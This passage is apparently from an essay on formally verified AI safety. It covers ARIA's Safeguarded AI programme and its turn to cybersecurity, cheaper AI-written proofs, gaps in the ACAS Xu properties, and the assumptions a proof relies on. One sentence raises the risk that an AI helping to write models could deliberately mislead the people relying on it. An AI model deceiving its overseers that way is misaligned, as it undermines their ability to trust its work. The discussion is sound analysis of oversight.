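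ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The thesis says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

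The change of direction fits Dickson's prediction that verification would remain most useful for software, but ARIA gives other reasons for it, including the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the faster feedback available in software. There is also a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military programme in which verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

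In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. This combination is sensible because attackers can look for weaknesses in the assumptions as well as in the code. ARIA's *Funded projects* also listed a theoretical project on formally certifying AI agents as active in September 2026. But the thesis still described the main demonstrations as future work, so the programme had not settled the dispute about general systems.

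### What cheaper proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. People don't need to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program can check every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

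A proof is also harder to fake than a test result, because it has to cover every case in the stated claim. A program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases.

For ACAS Xu, proofs that took less computation would help most in verifying the network and the closed loop. If the HCAS safety proof took minutes of processor time instead of hundreds of hours, developers could repeat it every time they changed the cost function or retrained a network. They could also try to cover more speeds, larger sensor errors and intruders that turn, and try to verify the full algorithm in the standard.

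A better prover can't prove a false claim. The prototype networks are unsafe from some starting positions, so a better prover would only find the dangerous encounters sooner, which is useful if someone then repairs the networks.

Faster proofs would not improve the claim itself either. Property 3 permits a turn towards the intruder, however quickly a tool proves it. The danger of relying on a weak claim grows if the same AI writes both the claim and the proof. The checker would accept a correct proof of a claim that was too weak to matter, and a long, flawless proof might make people less inclined to question the claim. According to Ammann's thesis, as proving scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine those carefully.

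AI may help with those as well. The thesis proposes tools in which people and AI write models together and the AI looks for hidden assumptions and surprising cases that meet the specification. Such a tool might have revealed the gap in property 3 early. Ammann doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because the AI could introduce mistakes or deliberately mislead the people relying on it.

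Dickson expected AI to give major help with modelling only once it was superintelligent, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for tasks such as drafting a model or looking for gaps in it, since AI already does much comparable work in programming. The objection about missing data has held up better. An AI could write a detailed model of a remote pilot in minutes, but it took NASA's trials to show how often real pilots ignore a change to the advised heading.

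### Questions to ask about a claim of verified safety

A proof covers only the system it describes, so a proof about the prototype networks doesn't cover the standardised ACAS Xu. Matching a proof to a system is harder for a chatbot that people use over the internet. Dickson points out that a user who receives a safety proof can't tell whether it belongs to the model that is answering. The company might have updated the model since the proof was written. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. The 2026 thesis still lists this as an open challenge, so users would need an independent auditor with access to the company's computers.

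The property "this DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful" is a claim about all of human biology. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, suggests proving a much narrower property in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This is far more achievable, but the board has to make all the biological judgements. If it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make that sequence and the proof will still be correct. Similarly, a proof that a network perfectly copies a score table would still be correct if the table were faulty.

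A proof about a system applies only to the environment it assumes. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A proof about its code might assume that attackers can only send data through the network and that the processor works as designed, but either assumption could be false. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. An attacker could also steal an operator's password and use a connection that the firewall correctly allows. The ACAS Xu proofs similarly assume that an intruder aircraft flies straight, although one that turns usually isn't doing so to defeat the system.

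Applying a proof to a real environment requires evidence that its assumptions hold there. One team in ARIA's programme is modelling the supply chains that deliver medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built mathematical models of the processes. Interviews are a reasonable start, but they show how people believe the system works. A proof that a hospital will never run out of a drug might assume that no delivery takes longer than 30 days. To test that assumption, the team would need delivery records, preferably from a year that included a shortage and wasn't used to build the model. If one delivery took 45 days, the proof would not apply to that hospital, even if every step was correct.
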